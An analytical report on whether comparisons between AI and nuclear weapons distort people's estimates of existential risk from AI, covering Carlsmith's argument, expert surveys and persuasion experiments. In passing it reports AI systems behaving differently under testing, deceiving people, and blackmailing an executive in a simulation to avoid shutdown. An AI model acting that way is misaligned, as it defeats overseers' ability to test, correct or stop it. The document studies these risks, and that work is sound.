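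Two other passages use nuclear history as evidence. Carlsmith cites the safety records of nuclear power plants, nuclear weapons facilities and high-security biology laboratories to show how poorly people handle very dangerous things, which supports a higher probability for difficulty. Later he gives reasons to hope that people would correct their mistakes. Accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and he expects that in 1950 he would have predicted more use and spread of nuclear weapons than occurred. Both points support a lower probability for disempowerment.

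He doesn't say how much either passage affected his figures. If the poor safety record added five percentage points to difficulty and the record of restraint took five off disempowerment, the two probabilities without them would be 35% and 45%, and the overall estimate would still be 5.1%.

The remaining mentions matter less. Carlsmith notes that it was easier to cause a chain reaction than to build a safe reactor, just as it is easier to write an email program than a secure one. He also lists nuclear weapons among the ways an AI might harm people. Where he explains his six probabilities, the only nuclear reference is a footnote giving the cost of the Chernobyl accident, to help readers picture a trillion dollars of damage.

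In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith draws his main comparisons from sources other than nuclear weapons. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees cleverer than humans to explain why people might use AI systems they don't trust. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and win elections for whoever employs them, so people keep finding reasons to let them out of the laboratory. He uses climate change to explain why early warnings might not be enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to agree about the problem by the 1980s, but emissions continued. He concludes with images of a second advanced species and of playing with fire.

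Even a contrast with nuclear technology could distort an estimate. Engineers made reactors and aircraft safer by learning from accidents, but Carlsmith gives this reassuring precedent less weight because an AI might work against the people testing it. Some critics complain that people who worry about AI dismiss every reassuring precedent by saying that AI is different. The complaint would be fair if nothing else supported that claim.

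Carlsmith offers some support from software experiments. OpenAI trained AI players at hide-and-seek, rewarding them only for hiding or finding, and the players learned to seize blocks and ramps. In another experiment, a computer scientist tried to limit how fast digital organisms reproduced. He tested each mutant separately and deleted any that reproduced faster than its parent, but the organisms evolved to stop reproducing during the test and resume afterwards. These systems were very simple, and Carlsmith says it is unclear how much planning the hide-and-seek players did. Still, the results are far more directly relevant to AI than anything that happened at a nuclear plant.

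*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses claims closely related to Carlsmith's and adds the precondition that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, which researchers can test on AI models. Carlsmith also expected "warning shots", early cases in which weaker systems seek power and people stop them. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which may be an example, but if LeCun is right that the agents did what they were asked to do, it was a different kind of failure.

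### How far an analogy could move the total

Carlsmith's argument doesn't need a premise about nuclear weapons, but comparing AI to them could influence the probabilities assigned to its steps. The comparison would most likely affect the steps on difficulty, damage and disempowerment, because these depend on judgements about how people behave around dangerous technology.

Someone who remembers that the bomb came before safe nuclear power may expect AI safety to lag too, and give a higher figure for difficulty. Someone who believes that the Manhattan Project knowingly risked igniting the atmosphere may expect companies to release systems they know to be dangerous, and give a higher figure for damage. Disempowerment depends partly on whether societies change course after a frightening accident. Someone may doubt that they will because of the arms race, or be more hopeful because of the eighty-one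 years without nuclear war.

There is less room to raise the total through the other three premises. The story of Fermi's pile might make someone surer that powerful AI will be feasible by 2070, but even certainty would add less than three percentage points to the total. Certainty about incentives would bring the total to 6.4%. Someone who pictures the result as a nuclear wasteland might raise the catastrophe premise from 95% to 100%, which would bring the total to 5.4%.

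The next table shows what happens when only difficulty, damage and disempowerment change.

| Change | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Difficulty up 10 points | 6.4% |
| Damage up 10 points | 5.9% |
| Disempowerment up 10 points | 6.4% |
| All three up 10 points | 9.3% |
| All three down 10 points | 2.4% |
| All three up 20 points | 15.1% |
| All three certain | 49.4% |

Adding ten points to each of the three therefore nearly doubles the estimate:

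0.65 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.95 ≈ 9.3%

Ten percentage points is a lot for one comparison to add. Going from 40% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, while the Soviet spies in the earlier example had a ratio of 1.3. But even a ratio of 1.3 at each of the three premises would raise the total to about 7.5%. A comparison that makes someone slightly more pessimistic about every premise can therefore raise the total without making any single estimate look strange.

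If a distortion raised the total from 5.1% to 9.3%, nobody could detect it from the number alone, because both figures fall within Carlsmith's ordinary range. He says his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind. With the most optimistic and most pessimistic figures he tried, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%.

An analogy would have to change Carlsmith's figures much more to explain the highest estimates. His figures for difficulty, damage and disempowerment would have to rise from 40%, 65% and 40% to about 75%, 90% and 75% for the total to reach 25%, the median among the AI safety leaders. Part of that gap exists because the leaders' question ran to 2100 and included extinction by any AI route. Even certainty about all three steps would leave the total just under 50%. Anyone with a p(doom) of 90% who accepts this argument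 must also be nearly certain that people will build these systems and have strong reasons to do so.

Breaking an estimate into steps can also make it too low. People are often reluctant to give any claim a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to reduce the product. If someone divides a certain event into ten steps and gives each one 95%, the result is 60%. Carlsmith tried to check for this by rewriting his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. That gives 4.6%, close to his original estimate, but he admits he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

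He also restated the argument in terms of avoiding disaster, and put the probability of that at about 95%. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* made the same conversion and thought 95% seemed "an awful lot of confidence", though it is logically equivalent to a 5% risk. If this rewording can make someone want to revise an estimate, nuclear comparisons are only one of several influences on estimates to worry about.

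### Barnett's case against analogies

The researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that people often use analogies about AI risk in place of evidence. He wrote that these analogies give listeners a detailed picture of how AI will behave even when nobody has a credible model to support it. His examples include Hinton comparing an AI takeover to nuclear war, on the grounds that everyone loses, and Carlsmith comparing AI to an engineered virus that becomes harder to contain as it spreads.

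Barnett's main complaint is that people choose analogies to fit their conclusions. One AI researcher had compared training an AI to raising a chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but tear off its keeper's face as an adult. Barnett asked why the animal was not a golden retriever. People raise both without fully understanding their minds, but only the chimpanzee makes training an AI sound like a mistake. He made a similar objection to comparing AI training with human evolution, which produced people who use birth control although natural selection had favoured reproduction. He thought human learning within a lifetime was at least as natural a comparison.

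Selective use of analogies weakens them as evidence when estimating p(doom). History and nature contain so many examples that a worried person could find a frightening parallel, and a calm person a soothing one, whether or not AI was dangerous. A parallel that someone would have found either way has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Barnett proposes collecting every relevant case before counting how many went badly, as a forecaster should do with a reference class.

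Barnett accepts analogies as a way to explain an idea or show that something is possible, and several replies defended them on those grounds. The chimpanzee example shows that a young creature's good behaviour does not guarantee the adult's, which is useful to anyone who thinks kind treatment will be enough to make an AI kind. Barnett agreed that the example showed misalignment was possible, but said it gave no reason to think it likely. A p(doom) estimate requires reasons of that kind. Showing that something is possible should change a person's estimate only if they had thought it impossible or had overlooked it.

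A different reply questioned whether anyone can discuss machines that do not yet exist without using analogies. Barnett expected AI systems to fit into society much as helpful colleagues do, and he described this as a simple extension of current trends. The critic answered that choosing which trends to extend also relies on informal comparison, but one that is hidden and so cannot be challenged. Barnett had presented his picture as an illustration, not an argument, but the objection applies to anyone who bases a numerical estimate on such a picture.

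Another commenter suggested treating analogies as weak evidence and letting a model or an uncontroversial reference class override them. If two people can keep answering each other with equally plausible comparisons, neither has found a reference class. By that standard, "technologies like nuclear weapons" is an analogy, since people disagree about what else belongs in the group.

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, which refers readers to Barnett's critique, explains how an argument by analogy works. For example, cigarettes may do more harm than good, and governments regulate them. AI may also do more harm than good, so governments should regulate it too. The conclusion follows only if AI and cigarettes are similar in the ways that matter for regulation, but they don't have to be similar in other ways.

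Carlsmith's use of nuclear safety records can be put in the same form. Organisations have had accidents with nuclear weapons despite knowing the danger. AI companies are also fallible organisations handling something dangerous, so they will probably have accidents too. This argument depends on how organisations behave, so the differences between software and uranium don't undermine it. But it gives no reason to expect an accident to end in disempowerment, since no nuclear accident has come close to that.

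Hinton's comparison with nuclear war is even less informative about probability. If everyone loses when AI takes over, governments have a reason to cooperate, however likely a takeover is. Analogies can be important for making that kind of argument. LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* argues that metaphors strongly affect how people regulate a technology. Metaphors could have that effect without changing anyone's p(doom).

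### The reasons experts give

People who disagree with Carlsmith's total mostly point to his premises. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, filled in the probabilities without first seeing Carlsmith's and got 3%, later adjusted to about 4%. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah says the difference is mainly because he is more optimistic about possible remedies. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, calls 5% "much too low". Shah's summary lists three main disagreements about the subject itself, the first being that Soares expects advanced AI to arrive much sooner.

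Shah's result shows that someone could reach nearly the same total as Carlsmith without anchoring on his numbers, though both used Carlsmith's premises. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* uses different steps. It assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, by 2070, and estimates a 6% chance of a catastrophe from losing control of it. Carlsmith's corresponding figure is 7.9% if feasibility is treated as certain. The paper adds another 6% for catastrophes in which people have not lost control, including those where AI makes other existential risks worse.

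Field's survey compared how strongly different groups of experts agreed with common reasons for and against concern. It defined AGI more strictly, as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
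| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| People can always switch off an AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The groups differ surprisingly little on whether advanced AI will try to preserve itself, but much more on how soon it will arrive and whether people could switch it off. In Carlsmith's terms, they disagree more about feasibility and disempowerment than about whether AI will seek power. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, so that group's averages are rough.

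Experts who knew more about AI safety also tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be right, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The relationships are also weak. Familiarity with the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

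Field also asked what people most often get wrong about catastrophic risk from AI. Some experts said the real danger was companies using AI unethically, or gradual damage to society through fake news and inequality. One thought the biggest mistake was to rule out catastrophe, and another said that current methods do not lead to general AI. Field published only a selection of the answers, none of which compares AI to nuclear weapons.

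### Stated reasons and real causes

Carlsmith's report shows that a person can argue for a p(doom) of about 5% without a premise about nuclear weapons. It can't show that the bomb didn't influence him, because people don't always know why they hold their beliefs. Someone could settle on a number first, under the influence of a film about Hiroshima, and then assign six premises probabilities whose product matches it. Changing a few of those probabilities by ten percentage points would usually be enough to produce the match.

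Carlsmith says he would feel much less worried if he learned that one or more of the premises were false. This is some evidence that his belief depends on the premises and that he didn't just add them later to justify it. But he is predicting his own reaction, and that prediction doesn't explain why he gave disempowerment 40% rather than 30%.

Carlsmith also acknowledges that the people he talks to most about AI risk are friends and colleagues who are "*heavily* selected for being concerned". He expects this to affect his thinking in ways that have nothing to do with the truth, and says he tried to allow for it when choosing his probabilities. If a colleague became worried because of the Manhattan Project and Carlsmith gave weight to that worry, nuclear history would have affected his estimate without appearing in his argument.

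The same problem affects the experts in Field's survey, who could only choose among reasons that Field offered or report the ones they were aware of. It also affects sceptics. LeCun may be calm for reasons other than the ones he gives, such as long experience of building systems that never threatened anyone. To find out whether a comparison changes people's estimates, researchers have to show it to only some people and then ask everyone for an estimate.

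## Experiments on what changes people's stated probability

No researchers appear to have published an experiment in which they showed a nuclear comparison to one group, withheld it from another, and asked both for their p(doom). Researchers have tested arguments, headlines, frightening articles and a public talk about AI, and some asked for a probability before and afterwards. In the closest experiment, researchers mixed nuclear comparisons with other material and did not ask for a probability. The evidence on whether the analogy changes people's estimates is therefore indirect.

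### Why a comparison with the bomb might raise an estimate

One speaker in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, shared the critics' view that comparing AI to nuclear weapons implies an extreme, fatalistic outlook, and that this outlook is unwarranted because the comparison fails.

Research on dread gives this charge some psychological support. From the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate hazards such as handguns, pesticides and nuclear power. Lauriola (2024) recounts in *Apocalypse now or later* that the main predictor of perceived risk was dread, the gut fear of a hazard that seems deadly, catastrophic and beyond one's control, and that nuclear energy was still among the most dreaded hazards in a 2016 study. If people judge AI partly by how it makes them feel, comparing it with the bomb could transfer some of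 that dread to AI.

Those studies compared hazards with one another but did not test whether mentioning a dreaded hazard makes a different one seem riskier. Slovic reported in 1987 that students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts on risk ranked it 20th. The experts' ratings mostly followed death rates, so dread may have less effect on people who study a danger for a living.

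Feelings about nuclear weapons don't always make people more cautious. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans in which several psychological biases increased support for nuclear strikes. One was psychic numbing, in which people feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows.

FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016) describes nuclear weapons as ranking "exceptionally low" among the American public's concerns. But in a 2023 poll cited by Rethink Priorities (2024), which let people pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55% chose nuclear war and 17% chose AI or robots. A nuclear comparison might therefore work by reminding people of a fear they already have but seldom think about.

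In 1981, the psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether irrelevant resemblances to history can sway people. Political science students read about an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small democracy, and recommended a US response. In one version, small details recalled the Second World War, with a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall and refugees in boxcars. In another, they recalled Vietnam, with a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall and refugees in small boats. Students who read the Second World War version recommended stronger intervention, though they did not rate the crisis as more similar to that war.

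A building's name is not evidence about the crisis (its likelihood ratio is 1 for any question about it), so the difference in recommendations was a distortion. This is the best experimental support for the claim that a historical parallel can mislead people without their noticing. But Gilovich measured recommendations, not probabilities, and hid the parallels in the details. People who compare AI with the bomb do so openly, which gives listeners a chance to object. The experiment also shows that the effect depends on which historical event people are reminded of, so a reminder of Hiroshima might raise someone's p(doom), while a reminder of eighty-one years without nuclear war might lower it.

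### The "Doomsday" packet

The experiment that comes closest to testing the charge is in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that a model "thinks", changes how people see it. The researchers gave most of their 815 American participants neutral articles about AI, written with or without such language. To check that reading could change people's views at all, they gave another 97 participants a "Doomsday" packet of seven or eight pages about the dangers of AI.

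The packet contains several nuclear comparisons. One passage tells the story of the Soviet submarine off Cuba in 1962, then warns that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". In another, Hinton recalls how he used to justify his work by paraphrasing Oppenheimer, who said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it. But the packet also covers AI systems that deceive people, Hinton's departure from Google, and a simulation in which an AI model blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down.

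After reading the packet, people viewed AI's effect on society less favorably and had less confidence in safety testing, with average drops of 0.40 and 0.32 points respectively on five-point scales. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which here compare how probable the data are if the packet had an effect with how probable they are if it had none. The factor was about 147,000 for views about society and 37 for safety testing.

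Fear of losing control of AI is closer to p(doom), but the result was inconclusive. Agreement with statements about losing control fell slightly, from 3.21 to 3.07, but the statements in the second survey were more extreme. Before reading, people considered whether advanced AI might become harder to override, and afterwards whether humans might be unable to turn it off.

Comparison with the other groups, which answered the same two sets of questions, suggests that the packet did have an effect. All the groups started at about 3.2. The groups that read neutral articles ended between 2.4 and 2.9, while the Doomsday group ended at 3.07. Hou and colleagues did not test this difference, but it probably means that the packet made losing control seem more plausible than neutral reading did. The comparison can't separate the effect of the nuclear passages from that of the blackmail.

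The human-sounding language made little difference. With both kinds of neutral article combined, the data favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures. A mention of nuclear weapons may also have little effect if it works like colourful wording, but the Doomsday results suggest that it could have a larger effect if readers take it as a fact about the danger.

### Showing people one argument each

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the most direct test of how arguments change p(doom). The group surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Participants first gave a probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". Each then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave the probability again.

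One of the eleven arguments was a control. Participants read that it was an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to making music.

In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The ten real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points, from 24%. This small effect is uncertain. If 175 of 500 people change their answers, and each is as likely to go up as down, a split at least as uneven as 100 to 75 happens by chance about 7% of the time.

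The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human activity getting out of control: people with bad aims using AI, AI helping to create other catastrophic technologies, and change happening too fast. Arguments about AI as a rival to humans, such as a second intelligent species, came next. Those near the bottom included arguments that nobody understands how AI systems work, that AI's effects will be large, and that many AI systems interacting could cause trouble. Only two arguments raised estimates less than the music argument, which people nonetheless rated the third most compelling.

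With only about 45 people for each argument, much of this ranking could be noise. Individual answers were also hard to interpret. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. None of the descriptions of the eleven arguments includes a nuclear comparison. The argument about catastrophic technologies comes closest, but its premise is that AI might help people make dangerous weapons, which does not depend on AI being like a bomb.

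Counterarguments had a much clearer effect. In an early round, each argument came with objections listed below it, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. When AI Impacts removed the objections, estimates went up overall. People usually hear nuclear comparisons without objections. The story of Fermi's pile, for example, might raise a listener's estimate when told alone but lower it when the teller adds that Fermi had a precise model and AI researchers have none.

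### The Harvard talk

A longer and more personal presentation changed people's answers more. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

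The 89 participants twice estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the participants, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down.

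How far people moved depended on how much they already knew.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The expert row depends on two people who lowered their estimates, so it is weak evidence that experts' estimates fell. It is better evidence that the talk did not raise experts' estimates as it raised newcomers'. The groups started with similar estimates, so a lack of room to go higher does not explain the experts' result.

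The experiment had no control group. Kestin and Soares calculate that the overall pattern of changes is 3,734 times as likely under a real tendency to raise estimates as under an equal chance of raising or lowering them. That practically rules out chance, but not other causes. People who have just spent an hour with a persuasive speaker may feel they ought to give a higher number, even anonymously. An audience that came to hear about the end of the world may also respond differently from other people. A comparison group could have heard a talk on another subject and answered the same questions. The music argument served as this kind of comparison in the AI Impacts survey.

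The account of the event mentions no nuclear comparison in the talk. But the first survey also asked whether people agreed with the 2023 statement on AI extinction, so everyone read the words "nuclear war" before giving their second estimate. No group skipped that question, so its effect, if any, is unknown.

### Headlines and frightening articles

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments, three University of Zurich studies with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none.

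Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one study and 0.25 in another. These ratings don't quite measure probability, because someone can think AI capable of a disaster without expecting one. To address this, Hoes and Gilardi also had people rate how likely each outcome was within ten years. That rating is the closest measure to p(doom), but their article gives no estimate of how the existential headlines changed it for existential risks.

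In her Oxford master's dissertation, summarised in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna Roniger measured how articles about AI affected people's estimates of existential risk. About 1,200 Americans read a frightening article, a hopeful one, one that moved from fear to hope, or, in the control group, nothing. All three articles explained that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most and the hopeful one the least. In the control group, 2% of people called existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 9% of those who read the frightening article. Estimates of the likelihood of an existential disaster within five or ten years followed the same pattern.

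This is good evidence that a short text can change stated likelihoods, and it suggests that fear is part of the reason. But the hopeful article also described efforts to reduce the risk, so readers who thought those efforts might work had good reason to give a lower figure. Readers also found the frightening article less credible, which partly cancelled the effect of the fear. A nuclear comparison could have the same drawback. In the survey on the 2023 statement, some people rejected the comparison because nuclear war seemed so much worse. Roniger advises caution about the results because the study tested many things without firm hypotheses and used only one article for each tone.

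Frightening material can also make people more hopeful about how others will respond. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an experiment in which some participants first decided whether to order a military strike against a possible existential threat, and 38% ordered it. This group as a whole then gave a 48% chance that the United States and China would agree not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons, compared with 39% in the control group. The evidence is fairly weak, since the combined result for the four questions had a p-value of 0.04. But if a vivid threat makes cooperation seem more likely, a reminder of the Cold War could lower some people's p(doom) for the same reason.

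### Anchors and answer formats

The argument from expert opinion did worst in the AI Impacts survey. The argument was that experts put substantial credence, "e.g. 5%", on human extinction. A reader of the results suggested that people had moved towards the 5%. The median starting estimate was 11%, so for most participants this would have meant lowering their estimate, even though the argument was intended to show that experts are worried.

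A shift towards the experts' 5% would look like anchoring, but it could also mean that people treated the figure as evidence. To separate the two, researchers would have to show some people the same 5% but present it as uninformative, for example as a number drawn at random. If those people also moved towards 5%, anchoring would explain the shift.

The way people enter their answers also affects what they report. AI Impacts had some people type a number, some move a slider and some press a button for a range. Those with buttons gave substantially lower estimates before they had read any argument, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made small answers seem acceptable. People with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same position twice.

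The largest effect of this kind comes from a public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament. When 912 college graduates answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample examples of low-probability events and asked for odds instead. Their estimates of extinction were about a million times lower.

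The follow-up changed two things at once, so either the examples or the use of odds could be responsible. Either way, a member of the public who says 5% may not have a stable belief that the chance of extinction is one in twenty. No plausible nuclear comparison would change an estimate by close to a factor of a million, except perhaps Compton's "three in a million" if people read it just before answering, because it is both an example of a tiny probability and a way of expressing one.

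An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the format had probably affected the tournament's forecasters less, because most of the experts had already formed views on the questions and superforecasters are used to converting between percentages and odds. This is plausible, but the institute had not tested it.

### Worry and willingness to act

A message can make people more worried, or more willing to support a policy, without changing the probability they give. Several experiments measured only worry or policy support.

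*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment that Tabi Ward led with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Participants read a short story about a harm from AI, such as a deepfake or a chemical weapon. Some versions followed one victim and others gave statistics. Every story increased concern, and those about an individual victim increased it slightly more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI.

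The atomic bomb has many victims whose stories can be told, while human extinction by AI has none yet. This could be one reason people who warn about AI use nuclear examples. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) think *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion because people knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. No one has comparable experience of an AI takeover.

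The researchers' own test compared 18 messages about AI on six themes. They repeatedly showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, strongest among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and those about existential risk came last. The researchers attribute the poor showing of existential risk partly to people's reluctance to think about death.

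This result is about which message makes people want to act, so messages about extinction may still change p(doom). Someone might accept that the danger is real and still be more willing to sign a petition about their children's safety. People can also support reducing the risk of extinction while thinking it unlikely. In a 2023 poll cited by Kestin and Soares, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, yet in the earlier American survey that Rethink Priorities describes, the median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%.

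Roniger also found that probability and policy support can respond differently. The frightening article raised support for a pause in AI development the most. All three articles raised support for regulation by a federal agency, and the hopeful one raised it slightly more than the others, though the difference could have been chance. Belief that regulation would work mattered as well as fear. An advocate who uses the nuclear comparison to win support for a treaty might therefore succeed without raising anyone's p(doom).

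### Whether specialists respond in the same way

The critics' charge is mostly about people who work on AI, but nearly all these experiments tested the public. The main exception is Field's survey of AI experts, in which each participant read one of four randomly assigned texts and rated the same nine statements before and after. One text was an excerpt from *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) by Stuart Russell, an AI researcher and textbook author. The essay opens with Szilard's fission experiment of 1939 and Rutherford's remark about moonshine. Field describes the excerpt only as a summary of fears about AI alignment, so it may not have included the nuclear part.

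The other texts were a well-known warning about several technologies, a vivid account of AI in the near future, and an ordinary news story used as a baseline. The experts found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the four texts had similar effects.

Only 87 experts continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large difference. Field also didn't ask for a probability, so someone could go from 5% to 10% and still tick "agree" both times. Still, together with the results from the ten self-described experts at Harvard and the tournament forecasters who hardly changed their minds in four months of argument, these results suggest that one more text or talk has little effect on specialists.

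Specialists may resist changing their estimates because they have thought the question through, or because they have already heard the arguments. If they have already heard them, the nuclear analogy might have affected their estimates years ago, and an experiment today would show no effect.

### A direct test

A proper test would start with a one-page case that AI could cause human extinction and give it to four groups in different versions:

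- the case alone
- the case with a paragraph comparing AI to nuclear weapons
- the case with the same facts but no mention of anything nuclear, for example that a leading scientist dismissed an earlier technology that was in use twelve years later
- the case with an equally long and vivid paragraph about a disaster that has no bearing on AI, such as a volcanic eruption

If the nuclear paragraph raised estimates more than the same facts presented without naming nuclear weapons, the difference would come from the bomb's associations. If reading about the volcano raised estimates just as much as the nuclear paragraph, any frightening image would have the same effect. A fifth group could read about the eighty-one years without nuclear war, to test whether a reassuring nuclear comparison lowers estimates as much as an alarming one raises them.

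All participants would estimate the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 and answer a separate question about disempowerment. They should type a number, because buttons and sliders affect the answers, and half should answer in odds. Researchers would first ask a few days before the reading, so that people could not just repeat a remembered figure. They would ask again right after the reading, and a month later to see whether any change lasted.

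This would show whether the comparison changes the numbers, but not whether the change is an error. To test that, researchers would also have to ask participants how probable the facts in the nuclear paragraph would be if AI were going to end in disaster, and if it were not. Dividing the first answer by the second gives each person's likelihood ratio for the facts. A ratio of 1.3, as in the example of the Soviet spies, should take someone from 5% to 6.4%. If their estimate rises to 10% instead, they have multiplied their odds by 2.1, and the extra 3.6 points are a distortion by their own standards. These answers would be rough, but the average over a large group could still reveal a gap between the ratios people give and how much they change their estimates.

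The groups would have to be large. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each is

n ≈ 16 × (s/d)²

where *s* is the standard deviation of people's estimates and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. Estimates of p(doom) vary enormously, so 25 points is a reasonable guess for *s*. Detecting a 5-point difference would then take about 400 people in each group, and a 3-point difference about 1,100. To detect an effect as small as the 1.3 points in the AI Impacts survey would take about 5,900. Using each person's change from their first answer would reduce these numbers, provided that their answers were fairly stable.

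Finding enough specialists is harder. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 people answered one of the questions about extinction or disempowerment. An experiment that split that many people into two groups could detect a difference as small as about 4 percentage points. That is a large change to expect from a paragraph, since the median answer was 5%.

Forecasting tournaments could run a simpler test by asking half the participants about nuclear war before AI and the other half about AI first. If thinking about nuclear war raises or lowers people's estimates for AI, the two groups' AI estimates should differ. But this would measure only the effect of being reminded of nuclear war, not any influence that nuclear history had on the forecasters years ago.

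## The Manhattan Project and the arms race as models for AI policy

Comparing AI to nuclear weapons can change the danger from AI as well as people's estimates of it. A government that models its AI policy on the Manhattan Project may fund a crash programme and prompt its rivals to do the same, while one that takes the Cold War as a warning may agree to limits that make a disaster less likely.

### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

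The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* recommends, first on its list, a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. All 12 members of the commission, which advises Congress, approved the report. The recommendation contains no safety condition. It would give the government broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in US defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

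The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, whereas the commissioners would pay private companies to do the work. Their goal is also less definite than a working bomb. They define AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, but add that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system could meet the first description but fall far short of the second, so it is unclear when the race would end.

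The Department of Energy, which inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories, soon adopted the phrase. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called for a "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 while visiting one of them, as Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported. That November, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (White House, 2025). But the mission's stated aim is to use AI to double the productivity of American science, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). That goal differs from reaching AGI before China, though the same computers could serve both.

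### How racing could raise the risk

A race leaves developers less time for safety work and, as *Superintelligence Strategy* warned, can make leaders accept more danger. Its effect on p(doom) can be calculated with the same sum used for fast and slow progress, replacing those two cases with a race and no race.

Suppose someone puts the chance of doom at 15% if the United States and China race and 5% if they don't, and thinks the two equally likely. Their p(doom) is 10%. If Congress then funds a crash programme, and they now think a race 80% likely, it rises to 13%:

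0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 5% = 13%

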